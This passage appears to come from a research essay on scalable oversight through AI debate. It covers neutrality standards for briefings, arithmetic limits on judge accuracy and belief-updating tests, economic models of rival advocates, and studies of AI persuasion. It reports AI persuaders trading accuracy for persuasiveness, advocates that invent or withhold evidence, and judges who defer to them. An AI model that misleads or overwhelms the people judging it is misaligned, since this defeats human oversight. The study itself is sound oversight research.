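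Stray and colleagues suggest one way to decide which positions to include. If a briefing has room for *k* positions and the population has *n* people, any sufficiently like-minded group of at least *n*/*k* people should find its view represented. With room for four positions, a quarter of the city's residents would be enough. They acknowledge that this rule represents people and not ideas. A sound objection known only to a few traffic engineers might be left out.

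### Equal approval from both sides

Stray and colleagues define neutrality by readers' reactions. They collect approval scores from people on each side of an issue and discard any response if another scores higher with one side and at least as high with the other. The remaining responses form the *Pareto frontier*, and the neutral response is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the two sides' scores.

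To test this, they chose 20 American political issues on which people disagree about values, including abortion, gun control and immigration. They took ten questions on each issue, some neutral and some heated, from Reddit posts and had AI models write eight responses to each question. Five were the ordinary replies of five different models. GPT-5.4 wrote the other three, two that each argued for one side and a *balanced* response with a short paragraph from each side's point of view and a closing sentence about trade-offs. Each of the 7,434 participants gave their own position on four issues and rated one response per issue.

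The scores run from 0 for strong disagreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response" to 1 for strong agreement, with 0.75 for plain agreement. These are some of the averages across the 20 issues:

| Response | Approval from the more conservative side | Approval from the more liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
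| GPT-5.4, ordinary reply | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, ordinary reply | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The table shows why the definition needs both parts. The two sides were as close in their opinions of Grok's replies as of the balanced ones, but both liked the balanced ones more. The one-sided replies did best with the side they favoured and badly with the other.

The balanced response met the definition best on 12 of the 20 issues, and the two sides' approval of it differed by less than five points on average. Readers' approval of it averaged less than ten points below their approval of a response that took their side. On abortion, however, conservatives' approval was 26 points lower for the balanced response than for the one that agreed with them. Some people object to hearing the other side at all, such as the participant who wrote of school vouchers, "There are not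 two sides of this coin".

The more liberal side liked the ordinary replies of four of the five models more than the other side did, so an experimenter who simply asks a model for a summary may get one that leans liberal. The same model would presumably lean the same way in a debate, but there it would also have to argue against that leaning, which nobody has to do in a briefing.

These results suggest that giving each side equal space can produce roughly equal approval. However, each balanced response was two short paragraphs of argument, closer to a pair of brief consultancies than to a summary of evidence. Approval might be less even for a briefing that set out the findings on traffic and air quality, especially if those findings favoured one side.

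A text can win high approval from both sides and still be incomplete, because people can't object to an omission they don't know about. A briefing on the road charge that left out both the Columbia study and the health department's reply might please supporters and opponents equally, since few people on either side would know that the research existed.

Equal approval doesn't mean a text is accurate, either. Participants rated what they read without checking it. Their ratings for approval, fairness, bias and inclusion rose and fell together, which suggests they were expressing one general attitude. The standard could even discourage accuracy. If opponents of the charge disliked reading that traffic sped up outside the zone, a writer aiming for equal approval would have a reason to play that finding down.

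Stray and colleagues accept that approval is not the same as truth. They expect readers to object to misleading arguments from the other side and weak arguments for their own side, which would push writers towards accuracy, but they leave this for future research. They chose questions of value rather than fact, and most policy decisions involve both. An experimenter using their standard would still need a subject expert to check for errors and omissions.

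They also think a neutral text can change people's opinions. A writer could guarantee that opinions stayed the same only by hiding the facts most likely to change them. If one side has better arguments, they think those arguments should persuade. A briefing can therefore move many councillors towards the charge and still be neutral.

### What human deliberation shows about briefings

Organisers of *deliberative polls*, in which a representative sample of the public discusses policy in small groups before answering a survey, have been writing balanced briefings for decades. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* lists the usual ingredients as vetted briefing materials, moderated discussions, and panels of competing experts who answer questions. When someone asked how participants could accept that the experts were neutral, the Stanford Woods Institute replied that balanced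 advisory groups vet the materials, and that participants rate the materials and the experts very highly. The vetting is a check on the content by people likely to disagree, while the ratings are a form of approval, with the weaknesses just described.

The polls mostly can't show what the briefings do by themselves. PolicyEd, an educational site run by the Hoover Institution, describes an event in Dallas whose organisers compared participants with 844 people who stayed at home. Participants received the briefing, joined the discussions and spent three days with other people, while the control group did none of these. Comparing a debate with unaided judgment raises the same problem. O’Malley, Farrell and Suiter, in *Assessing the impact of deliberation and information on opinion change*, complain that researchers rarely use control groups, and so can't tell whether discussion or information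 changed people's opinions.

Two studies did try to separate them, and their results differ. In *When Does Deliberation Begin* (2003), Goodin and Niemeyer followed a citizens' jury, a small group of people who study an issue together, on an Australian environmental question. Jurors' attitudes changed more while they were receiving information than during the formal discussion. Goodin and Niemeyer attribute much of this to "deliberation within", in which people weigh the arguments in their own heads as they learn about an issue. They suggest that theorists of democracy have overemphasized talking.

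If the same is true of judges in AI debates, a good briefing could have much of the effect of a debate. But this was only one jury, and it received the information first, so jurors may have had fewer reasons left to change their minds when the discussion began. If they had talked first and read afterwards, the discussion might have looked more important.

Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010), in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, ran an experiment within a deliberative poll around New Haven, Connecticut, to deal with the problem of order. The 133 participants received balanced briefings on two local issues, an airport expansion and a plan for towns to share revenue. Half then discussed revenue sharing first and the airport second, and the other half did the reverse. The researchers could therefore compare people who had discussed an issue with people who had so far only had the chance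 to read about it.

*Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that runs policy experiments, reports that the discussions caused most of the change in opinion on revenue sharing, which few people knew much about. The briefing materials, the invitation and casual conversation accounted for less. Discussion had a smaller effect on opinions about the airport, a prominent local issue, probably because people had already heard the arguments.

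The two findings may conflict less than they seem to. The New Haven participants got their briefings before the event and could have left them unread, whereas the Australian jurors took in information during the proceedings. If the New Haven participants only skimmed the briefings, they would have learned many of the facts during the discussion, and part of the apparent effect of talking would have been an effect of information. An experiment comparing debate with a briefing could have the same problem if judges read the debate under supervision and the briefing at home.

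More recent evidence may settle some of this. In *Exploring the Mechanisms of Deliberation and Opinion Change*, Tabero, Maier and colleagues (2025) set out to compare information, private reflection and online discussion in a single experiment because researchers still knew little about what each contributes.

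## What can the differences prove without an answer key?

Carro and colleagues kept to questions with known answers because a debate that moves people on a subjective question has not necessarily improved their judgment. Such questions would need other measures, such as bias and fairness, and the team has left them for a separate paper. Even without an answer key, though, verdicts limit how much more accurate one condition can be than another, and they can reveal that something irrelevant is swaying the judges.

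The arithmetic assumes that each question has two possible answers and that exactly one is right, even if nobody knows which. "Did the road charge make New York's air cleaner?" fits this assumption well enough, but "Is the toll fair?" may not, so it matters whether each result still holds when the assumption fails.

### How far apart can two conditions be?

Suppose an AI judge answers 100 questions after a debate, a fresh copy of it answers the same questions after a consultancy, and their verdicts differ on 18. On the other 82 questions, the verdicts are both right or both wrong, so they don't affect the difference in accuracy. On each of the 18, one verdict is right and the other is wrong. Debate's accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 18 percentage points lower than consultancy's to 18 points higher, depending on how many of those questions the debate verdict gets right. If it is right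 on 12 and the consultancy verdict is right on 6, debate's accuracy is 6 points higher.

So two conditions can't differ in accuracy by more than the verdict-change rate. If *v* is that rate and *s* is the share of changed verdicts on which debate is right, debate's gain in accuracy is *v* × (2*s* − 1). Without an answer key, an experimenter can measure *v* but not *s*.

Among the human judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment, how often people changed their answers was a poor guide to whether their accuracy improved. Consultancy changed 42.5% of people's first answers and debate changed 25%, yet accuracy fell by 2.5 points after consultancy and rose by 16.3 points after debate. Without the answer key, consultancy would have seemed to have the larger effect, and nobody could have seen that its corrections and new errors nearly cancelled out.

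A low rate of changed verdicts is more informative than a high one because it sets a tighter limit on how much accuracy could have changed. In Elasky and colleagues' debates, 94–99% of verdicts stayed the same without the later rounds, so those rounds could have changed accuracy by at most one to six percentage points. This limit would hold even if nobody knew which programs worked. But it counts every question equally, and three changed verdicts in 100 could matter a great deal if they concern the three most dangerous proposals.

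When two conditions disagree on a question, at least one verdict must also be wrong. If they differ on 18 questions, their verdicts include at least 18 errors, so the two conditions can't both be more than 91% accurate.

With a separate group of people for each condition, experimenters have no pairs of verdicts to compare, but they can compare the shares choosing an answer, question by question. These figures are invented:

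| Question | Yes after a debate | Yes after a briefing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did traffic in the zone speed up? | 90% | 80% | 10 |
| Did traffic outside it slow down? | 30% | 50% | 20 |
| Did the air get cleaner? | 55% | 55% | 0 |

The debate group is 10 points more accurate on the first question if "yes" is right, and 10 points less accurate if "no" is right. The same reasoning applies to each question, so the overall difference in accuracy can be no larger than the average gap, which is 10 points. The gaps have to be calculated for each question before averaging, because the groups' overall "yes" rates, 58% and 62%, make them look closer than they were.

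Chance inflates this average. Suppose 25 people judge each question in each condition, and both conditions would split the wider population evenly. The two shares will still differ by about 11 points on a typical question, because a sample of 25 rarely divides exactly as the population would. With 100 people in each group, the typical gap is still nearly six points. The inflated figure remains a safe limit on average, but it no longer shows that the conditions had different effects. Experimenters can measure how much of it is noise by comparing two groups that receive the same treatment.

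Many human experiments have too few judges per item to use the method. Carro and colleagues' main debate and consultancy groups each had fewer people than there were pairs of statements, so most pairs had one judge or none.

Disagreement within a single group also limits how accurate that group can be. If 55% of the debate group say the air got cleaner and 45% say it did not, the group's accuracy on that question is either 55% or 45%. The debate group's majorities on the three questions are 90%, 70% and 55%, so its average accuracy is at most about 72%. For the briefing group, the maximum is about 62%. But the debate group's accuracy could also be as low as about 28%, if the majority was wrong every time, so its greater consensus does not show that it is more accurate.

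The assumption that each question has exactly one right answer may fail. For example, the best policy may be a charge with a discount for low earners, when the judge could choose only between a flat charge and none. Two differing verdicts may then both be wrong, in which case neither condition gains from the disagreement. The limit still holds, because matching verdicts earn the same score and each disagreement can change the difference by at most one question.

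The limit also holds for questions of value, in a weaker form. If a reader marks the verdicts of both conditions by the same standard of fairness, whatever it is, and only 18% of the verdicts differ, the two scores can't be more than 18 percentage points apart. This is true only if the score depends on the verdict alone. A councillor who weighed the evidence and one who tossed a coin may give the same verdict, but someone who cares about the reasons would not score them equally.

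### What does agreement with a random advocate show?

Even without an answer key, the experimenter knows that an assigned consultant who argues every question both ways is wrong exactly half the time.

Suppose a judge agrees with the consultant in 80 of 100 consultancies. The consultant was right in only 50, so at least 30 of those agreements were mistakes. This is the best the judge could have done:

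| | Consultant right | Consultant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge agrees | 50 | 30 |
| Judge disagrees | 0 | 20 |

At best, the judge is right in the 50 cases where it accepts a correct argument and the 20 where it rejects a wrong one, so its accuracy is at most 70%. In general, if a judge agrees with the consultant at a rate *a* of one half or more, its accuracy is at most 1.5 − *a*, which we call the *deference cap*. The cap falls from 100% for a judge that agrees half the time to 50% for one that always agrees.

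The cap is quite restrictive for some judges in earlier experiments. In Arnesen and colleagues' study, the untrained GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, so its accuracy could be at most 78%. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, judges agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, so their accuracy had to be below 60%.

People also defer to consultants. Judges in Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 experiment ended up agreeing with the consultant in 327 of 448 consultancies (73%), which caps their accuracy at about 77%. Their actual accuracy was 60%. An experimenter without the answer key could have told from the cap that something was wrong, but not how badly the judges had done.

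The *advocate effect* expresses agreement with the advocate as a difference. If 70% of councillors back the road charge after hearing its advocate and 40% back it after hearing the opponent, the effect is 30 points. When each answer gets an advocate equally often, the effect equals 2*a* − 1, where *a* is the rate of agreement with the advocate. The councillors agree with one advocate 70% of the time and with the other 60%, so *a* is 65% and the effect is 30 points. At 80% agreement, the effect is 60 points. If an AI judge with that effect hears each question twice, once from each advocate, its verdict depends on the advocate for at least 60 questions in 100.

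Unlike Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues' agent score difference, the advocate effect can be calculated without knowing which advocate was telling the truth. It also remains meaningful when a question has no right answer. A large advocate effect means that a coin toss largely settled the verdict, and few people would accept that a coin toss should settle whether the toll is fair, even if they disagree about the answer.

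The deference cap does not limit debate, because both answers have an advocate. The judge always agrees with one and rejects the other, so the agreement rate is 50% however well or badly the judge decides. Avoiding the cap therefore does not show that debate judges decide well. A judge who tosses a coin also agrees with a random consultant half the time, and so does one who always picks the wrong answer. With several judges per question, coin-tossers could be detected because they would split about evenly on every question, but the split would not reveal judges who were all wrong together.

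Experimenters can still apply the same arithmetic to anything assigned at random within a debate, such as speaking order. If the debater defending the right answer speaks last in half the debates and judges side with the last speaker 60% of the time, judges are right at most 90% of the time. Earlier work by Carro and colleagues suggested that judges may favour the second speaker when debaters take turns, so they made the debaters write simultaneously and prepared each debate in both orders.

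Verdicts don't show how sure the judge is, so in a further test the experimenter asks the judge after each consultancy how likely the argued answer is to be right. The argued answer is chosen at random and is right half the time, so these probabilities should average 50%. If they average 65%, the judge overestimates the argued answer's chance of being right by an average of 15 percentage points.

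A judge with strong opinions can pass this *average-belief test*. Someone who is 90% sure that the charge is a good idea gives 90% to the argued answer when the advocate supports the charge and 10% when the advocate opposes it, which averages 50%. Hearing the arguments should then raise the judge's belief in the argued answer in some cases and lower it in others. An argument can lower belief in its own conclusion because, if an advocate who could use any evidence offers only one weak study, the judge has reason to think that nothing better exists.

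High agreement with the consultant does not by itself prove that a judge has misread the arguments. A judge might give the argued answer a probability of 60% in 80 cases and 10% in the other 20. The average is 50%, so the judge passes the average-belief test, but the judge's verdicts agree with the consultant 80% of the time. If the probabilities are accurate, 48 of the 80 agreements and 18 of the 20 disagreements are correct, so accuracy is 66%. This judge has done as well as possible with one-sided material, and the low accuracy comes from the format.

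Both results depend more on the two-answer assumption than the limit on verdict changes does. Suppose neither answer is right on 20 of 100 questions. The consultant is then right only 40% of the time, so the probabilities should average 40%. The cap at 80% agreement falls from 70% to 60%. If both answers are acceptable on those 20 questions, the cap instead rises from 70% to 80%, and applying the usual cap would understate how accurate the judges could be.

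### Do the judge's beliefs move as they should?

The average-belief test is a special case of what statisticians call the *martingale property*, the rule that a rational person's current confidence equals the average confidence they expect to have later. Suppose a councillor is 60% sure that the charge reduced traffic and is about to read a debate. If the councillor expects to be 70% sure afterwards, the reason for that expectation is already a reason to be 70% sure now. The councillor can still expect the debate to change their mind. For example, they could have an even chance of ending at 80% or at 40%, because the average is still 60%.

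Without an answer key, an experimenter can record a judge's beliefs before and after the arguments on many questions, then check whether anything known in advance predicts the direction of the change.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used the starting belief as the predictor. They fitted a straight line to the results:

change in belief = *M* × starting belief + constant

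The score is the slope *M*, which should be zero for a rational reasoner. A positive score means that beliefs move further in the direction they already leaned, which He and colleagues call *belief entrenchment*. For example, with a score of 0.1 and a constant of −0.05, on average someone who starts at 80% ends at 83%, and someone who starts at 20% ends at 17%. A negative score means that high beliefs tend to fall and low ones to rise.

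The team tested six AI models, each with three sets of instructions, on forecasting questions, opinions posted to the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and decisions to accept or reject research papers. A model either reasoned step by step alone or debated a copy of itself. GPT-4o read each transcript as an outside observer and gave a probability after every step, so the debate scores approximate the beliefs of a debate judge.

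| Questions | Reasoning alone: average score | Significantly entrenched | Debate: average score | Significantly entrenched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 0.04 | 15 of 18 | −0.01 | 0 of 18 |
| Opinions and values | 0.10 | 18 of 18 | 0.07 | 4 of 18 |
| Paper decisions | 0.06 | 15 of 18 | 0.14 | 11 of 18 |

In He and colleagues' combined analysis, debate reduces entrenchment. The separate results clearly support this for forecasts but not for paper decisions, where the average score was higher with debate. On value questions, the drop from 18 significant results to 4 overstates the improvement because the debate estimates were less precise. For example, GPT-4o's score of 0.094 in debate was not significant, although its lower score of 0.067 when reasoning alone was. The score was positive in 17 of the 18 debate set-ups, and the average fell only from 0.10 to 0.07. The scores also measure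 entrenchment per step, which makes transcripts of different lengths harder to compare.

The main evidence that the score indicates poor judgment comes from the forecasts, whose outcomes later became known. Set-ups with scores further from zero made less accurate forecasts. For models reasoning alone, a score of about 0.04 accompanied forecasts that were worse than always answering 50%. For paper decisions, He and colleagues did not establish the same link, possibly because acceptance decisions are themselves inconsistent. Value questions have no measure of accuracy to compare with the score, so using it there relies on an analogy with forecasting.

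A probability is also harder to interpret on those questions. "I am 70% sure that traffic sped up" can be well or badly calibrated. But if "70%" describes how strongly someone feels that the toll is unfair, that feeling can grow predictably with thought without the person being irrational. The martingale property applies only if the number is the probability of something, such as the person judging the toll unfair after hearing every argument.

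Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derive another test from the same property. They measure uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability someone gives to an answer. Uncertainty is highest, at 0.25, when *p* is 50%, and zero when the person is certain. They measure movement by squaring each change in belief and adding the squares. For a rational person, average movement must equal the average reduction in uncertainty.

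One of their examples uses two tosses of a fair coin. The probability that both land heads starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to zero and the movement is 0.25², or 0.0625. If it is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a movement of 0.25² + 0.5², or 0.3125. These cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875. Uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875, to zero.

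When a belief changes from *p* to *q*, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty simplifies to (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*). By the martingale property, the average of *q* is *p*, so this difference averages zero.

In a debate, this test could catch a judge who is swayed by whoever spoke last. If the judge goes from 50% to 70% and back twice, the movement is 0.16 and the uncertainty has not fallen. One such sequence could happen by chance, but if movement persistently exceeded the fall in uncertainty over many debates, it would mean that the judge overreacts. Augenblick and Rabin found an excess of about 20% among more than 3,000 people who forecast geopolitical events.

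An average can look normal even when it combines opposite errors. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) gave 500 people clues of controlled strength. People treated very weak clues as about twice as strong as they were, but gave strong clues too little weight. Judges who did the same in debates would give too much weight to an anecdote about one driver and too little to a thorough traffic study, and the two errors could cancel out in the average.

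Conversely, measurement error can make a rational judge look irrational. Suppose a judge's belief stays at 70%, but the experimenter randomly measures it as 65% or 75%. The measurements show an average movement of 0.005 even though the belief never changed. High readings also tend to be followed by lower ones, which pushes the regression score below zero. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, simulated a perfectly rational reasoner and added noise like that in their own data. Its regression score was −0.035 instead of zero, and it appeared to have excess movement.

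Their corrections removed both errors but require at least three readings of each belief, so an experiment that measures beliefs only before and after a debate can't use them. The same bias may have made He and colleagues' scores too low, in which case the models were more entrenched than the table suggests. The bias is probably smaller in their scores, because GPT-4o rated all the steps of a transcript in one response and its errors likely carried over from step to step.

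After correction, the five AI models that Akke and colleagues studied overreacted to new data when choosing chemistry and biology experiments. He and colleagues' models became entrenched when they reasoned without new data. A debate judge's situation is somewhere in between, because a debate supplies new text but not always new evidence. We can't safely assume that a judge makes either error without measuring it.

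Few debate experiments have collected suitable data. Carro and colleagues asked for confidence in the chosen statement on a scale from "not at all" to "extremely", and a 50 on that scale need not mean a 50% chance of being right. Still, in a pool of their debate readers, accuracy was 61% overall and 75% among those who rated their confidence at 85 or more. But consultancy raised confidence more than debate did while accuracy fell, so the ratings can help identify the more reliable verdicts within one condition but can't be used to tell which condition is better.

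### A judge who passes the wrong test

A judge can pass the movement test and still do no better than chance. For example, a judge might start every question at 50%, hear one randomly assigned advocate, and always move to 80% in favour of that advocate's answer. Each belief changes by 0.3, so the movement is 0.3² = 0.09. Uncertainty falls from 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, a drop of 0.09. The two are equal, as they would be for a rational judge.

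These judges fail the average-belief test because they assign the argued answer an average probability of 80%, though it is right only half the time. They also agree with every advocate, so the deference cap limits their score to 50%, which is what they get.

The movement test misses the error because these judges start at 50%, which makes the factor (2*p* − 1) in the proof zero. The difference is then zero whatever the judge does next. Augenblick and Rabin point out this limitation themselves. The regression score can't detect the error either, because it needs starting beliefs that vary. This matters for debate experiments, which often use questions chosen because the judge has no idea of the answer.

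All these tests check whether something predicts the direction of a belief change. The predictor is the starting belief in He and colleagues' test, in effect its distance from 50% in Augenblick and Rabin's, and the side randomly assigned to the advocate in the average-belief test. An experimenter can use anything the judge knew before reading the arguments, but will find only the errors related to that predictor.

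A judge who pays no attention passes all of these tests. If the judge's beliefs never change, movement and uncertainty reduction are both zero, there are no changes to predict, and a randomly assigned advocate has no effect. Augenblick and Rabin note that ignoring a piece of evidence looks the same as never having received it. Akke and colleagues make a similar point about their AI models, which could choose poor experiments while updating rationally, or good ones while breaking the rule.

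No test that uses only verdicts and beliefs can identify the more accurate condition. Suppose debate judges scored 60% and consultancy judges 45% on some answer key. Reversing the key, so that right answers become wrong and vice versa, would give debate judges 40% and consultancy judges 55%. No judge would have changed a verdict or a belief, so the verdict-change rate, the advocate effect, the regression score and the amount of movement would be the same under both keys. These measures can still limit how large a gain could be or expose a fault.

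Choosing between the possible answer keys requires information from outside the experiment, but not about every question. If two conditions disagree on 18 questions out of 100, an expert can find the exact difference in accuracy by settling only those 18. This is feasible when the disagreements are about traffic speeds, but if they are about whether the toll is fair, the expert's answers would be more verdicts rather than an answer key.

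## When does a changed verdict show persuasion and not better judgment?

A changed verdict is most likely to be an improvement when the judge can check an advocate's claims and a rival has reason to reveal what that advocate leaves out. Economists have studied when competition between advocates informs a listener since at least the 1980s. Their models give debate some support but rest on assumptions that AI advocates often violate.

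### When do rival advocates inform a listener?

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) studied advocates who can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. If the listener is suspicious enough, even a lone advocate may reveal everything. Suppose a supporter of the road charge has a traffic study whose result is good, middling or bad for the charge. If the councillor treats silence as a sign of the worst result, the supporter will publish a good or middling result to avoid that impression. This works only if the councillor knows that the study exists, knows what the supporter wants and draws the right conclusion from silence.

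Milgrom and Roberts conclude that competition between advocates may be unnecessary for a well-informed, shrewd listener, and is generally not enough for one who is less informed or less shrewd. But when the advocates' interests are sufficiently opposed, the listener needs less knowledge and shrewdness, because each advocate wants to reveal the facts the other would hide.

In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) consider the problem of finding evidence. An employer cannot see how much effort an investigator puts into searching, and can base pay only on the decision that follows. An investigator who finds one strong fact on each side leaves the decision unchanged, as does one who finds nothing, so it is hard to reward the first without also rewarding the second. Two advocates with opposite goals avoid this problem because each gains by finding more evidence for its own side. Dewatripont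 and Tirole conclude that two opposed advocates are better than one unbiased investigator because the employer either learns more or pays less.

Debate may turn up more facts than a neutral briefing, because the briefing's writer may have little reason to keep looking. This advantage should shrink if the experimenter gives the briefing writer and the debaters the same documents, so that nobody has to search.

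Competition can also keep a listener uninformed. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) gives the example of two companies that each sell a drug. Each drug has a 20% chance of working well for any given patient. Half of the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work for them. Each company can either publish results that show every patient whether its drug will work for them or publish nothing. The table gives the share of all patients who buy from each company.

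| | B publishes nothing | B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| A publishes nothing | A 25%, B 25% | A 40%, B 20% |
| A publishes | A 20%, B 40% | A 34%, B 34% |

If only A publishes, it sells to the 20% of patients for whom its drug works. Among the other 80%, the half who always buy something choose B. Each company sells more by publishing nothing, whatever the other does. So neither publishes, although both would sell more if both did. The outcome would change if each company could also publish results about the other's drug, because each would choose to do so.

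Gentzkow and Kamenica derive a general condition from cases like this. Suppose each advocate, whatever the others reveal, can add enough to reach any more informative result that the whole group could produce. Then competing advocates never leave the listener with less information than colluding ones would, whatever the advocates want. Two copies of one AI model with the same documents come close to meeting this condition, but it fails for two AI systems that each defend their own traffic plan and know little about the other's.

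### How can a second advocate do harm?

*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) shows that adding an opponent can leave the listener worse off if revealing evidence is costly. Suppose the supporter of the road charge has a study that would make the councillor 70% sure the charge is a good idea (these numbers are invented). If the supporter stays silent, the councillor will be 55% sure, allowing for the chance that the supporter is hiding something. Publishing the study would raise the councillor's confidence by 15 points, so it is worthwhile for the supporter if the cost is equivalent to 10 points.

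Suppose there is now also an opponent with a separate study. The supporter has seen good evidence, so they expect the truth to favour the charge. They therefore expect the opponent's study, or the opponent's failure to produce one, to remove some of the councillor's doubt. Publishing would still bring the councillor to 70% on average, but the councillor might now reach 62% even if the supporter stays silent. The gain from publishing falls to 8 points, so the supporter keeps quiet. The councillor learns whatever the opponent reveals but loses the supporter's study, and sometimes ends up with less information overall.

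The effect reverses if hiding evidence, rather than revealing it, has a downside in itself for the advocate, for example because someone may discover the omission and punish it. Each advocate then reveals more when the other does, and a second advocate always helps the listener. If neither hiding nor revealing evidence has a downside in itself, an opponent does not change what the first advocate reveals, and the listener gains another source.

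Disclosure has something like a cost in AI debates, because a debater with 100 words per turn has to give up one point to make another. Concealment does too, because a debater loses credibility when an opponent exposes an omission. Kartik and colleagues' model suggests that a developer could improve debates by raising the cost of concealment, for instance by penalising debaters for omissions that come to light.

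In an earlier model, *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (2017), the same economists found that experts also search less when others are searching. A listener may therefore do better with one biased expert than with several, even if some of the others are biased in the opposite direction. This conflicts with Dewatripont and Tirole's conclusion, but in their model an employer decides how to reward the advocates, as an AI developer would.

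### Do AI advocates fit the models?

The case for rivalry is strongest when advocates can hide evidence but not invent it, and AI advocates can do both. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 AI models try to persuade almost 77,000 British adults on 707 political issues. They then checked about 467,000 factual claims the models had made, using an AI fact-checker whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals.

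Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but methods that made the models more persuasive usually made their claims less accurate. The most persuasive of eight sets of instructions told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed those instructions, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Conversations with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions contained about 22 claims each, of which 30%, or six or seven, were inaccurate. The average conversation contained between five and six claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

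The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the team told one model to make information up, its claims became less accurate but it persuaded no more people. Persuasion rose with the number of claims, by about 0.3 percentage points for each extra claim. A model pushed to produce more claims probably also makes more mistakes.

In a debate, an opponent can expose a false claim, but correcting one usually takes more words than making it. Gentzkow and Kamenica point out that their model assumes no advocate can drown out another by sending many useless messages. An AI advocate that makes 22 claims in a conversation may be able to drown out its opponent.

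Listeners are also poor at checking what they are told. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in text conversations about ten British policy proposals. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and professional canvassers from a fundraising firm. The study measured how far people's agreement with a proposal moved, compared with a control group who had chatted to an AI about something non-political.

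| Persuader | Movement towards the persuader's side |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | 13.9 points |

Of the people who opposed a proposal at first, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the groups of humans.

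The AI wrote nearly 300 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When held to the debaters' length and speed, the AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion. The share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up.

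These people heard only one side, so the experiment is closer to consultancy than to debate. In a debate between equally skilled AI systems, the opposing effects might largely cancel out. The ten proposals also had no answer key, so the 13.9 points measure only how far people moved, not whether their judgment improved.

Debaters usually have the same evidence, because experimenters tend to use two copies of one model, but the copies also share gaps and habits. In Krishna and Morgan's *A Model of Expertise* (1999), a listener never benefits from consulting a second expert biased in the same direction as the first. Debaters who argue for opposite answers can still share a bias on a particular point. If training has made a model reluctant to discuss which neighbourhoods pay most of the toll, the councillor may not hear about it from either side.

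People often take silence as confirmation instead of discounting it. Many participants in Recchia and colleagues' second study did so when they found nothing that contradicted GPT-4's answer. On Milgrom and Roberts' account, listeners like these have the most to gain from an opponent, provided the opponent knows the missing fact and has room to mention it.

### Relying on AI more without judging better

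Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested what happens when an AI system explains its answer. They asked 320 people to decide either whether students would pass a course or whether workers earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's predictions, and some also read explanations in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The researchers knew the true outcomes, and the predictions were right roughly 70% of the time.

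The experiment found no evidence that people who read explanations were more accurate than people who saw only the AI's predictions. Those who read explanations did follow the AI more often, and this increase was at least as large when the AI was wrong as when it was right. Neutral explanations produced the clearest increase. Somewhat persuasive explanations had a borderline effect, and extremely persuasive ones had a weaker effect, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. Removing persuasive language therefore does not remove the problem, because even a plain explanation gives people reasons to accept the answer.

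Greater reliance can even raise accuracy without any improvement in judgment. Suppose an AI system is right 70% of the time, and people start to follow it five percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong. Their accuracy rises by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 percentage points. An experiment with 320 people could easily miss a gain that small. Better judgment would widen the gap between how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones.

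### Winning without the better case

A debate can change judges' verdicts for reasons unrelated to the merits, such as the debaters' unequal skill, the length of their arguments, or one side being easier to argue. Comparing the debate with consultancy, a neutral briefing or unaided judgment can reveal such a problem if the alternative doesn't share it, because the verdicts will tend to differ. When both have the same problem, their verdicts will tend to agree, which makes the debate's result look more reliable than it is.

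AI models differ in how persuasive they are. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested four models on people who disagreed with the position the model was defending. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 16.7% of people to its side, and Grok 4 moved 10.7%. Models' persuasive skill is also changing quickly. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found chatbots about as persuasive as campaign advertisements, but in the 2026 experiments newer models were clearly more persuasive than the advertisements.

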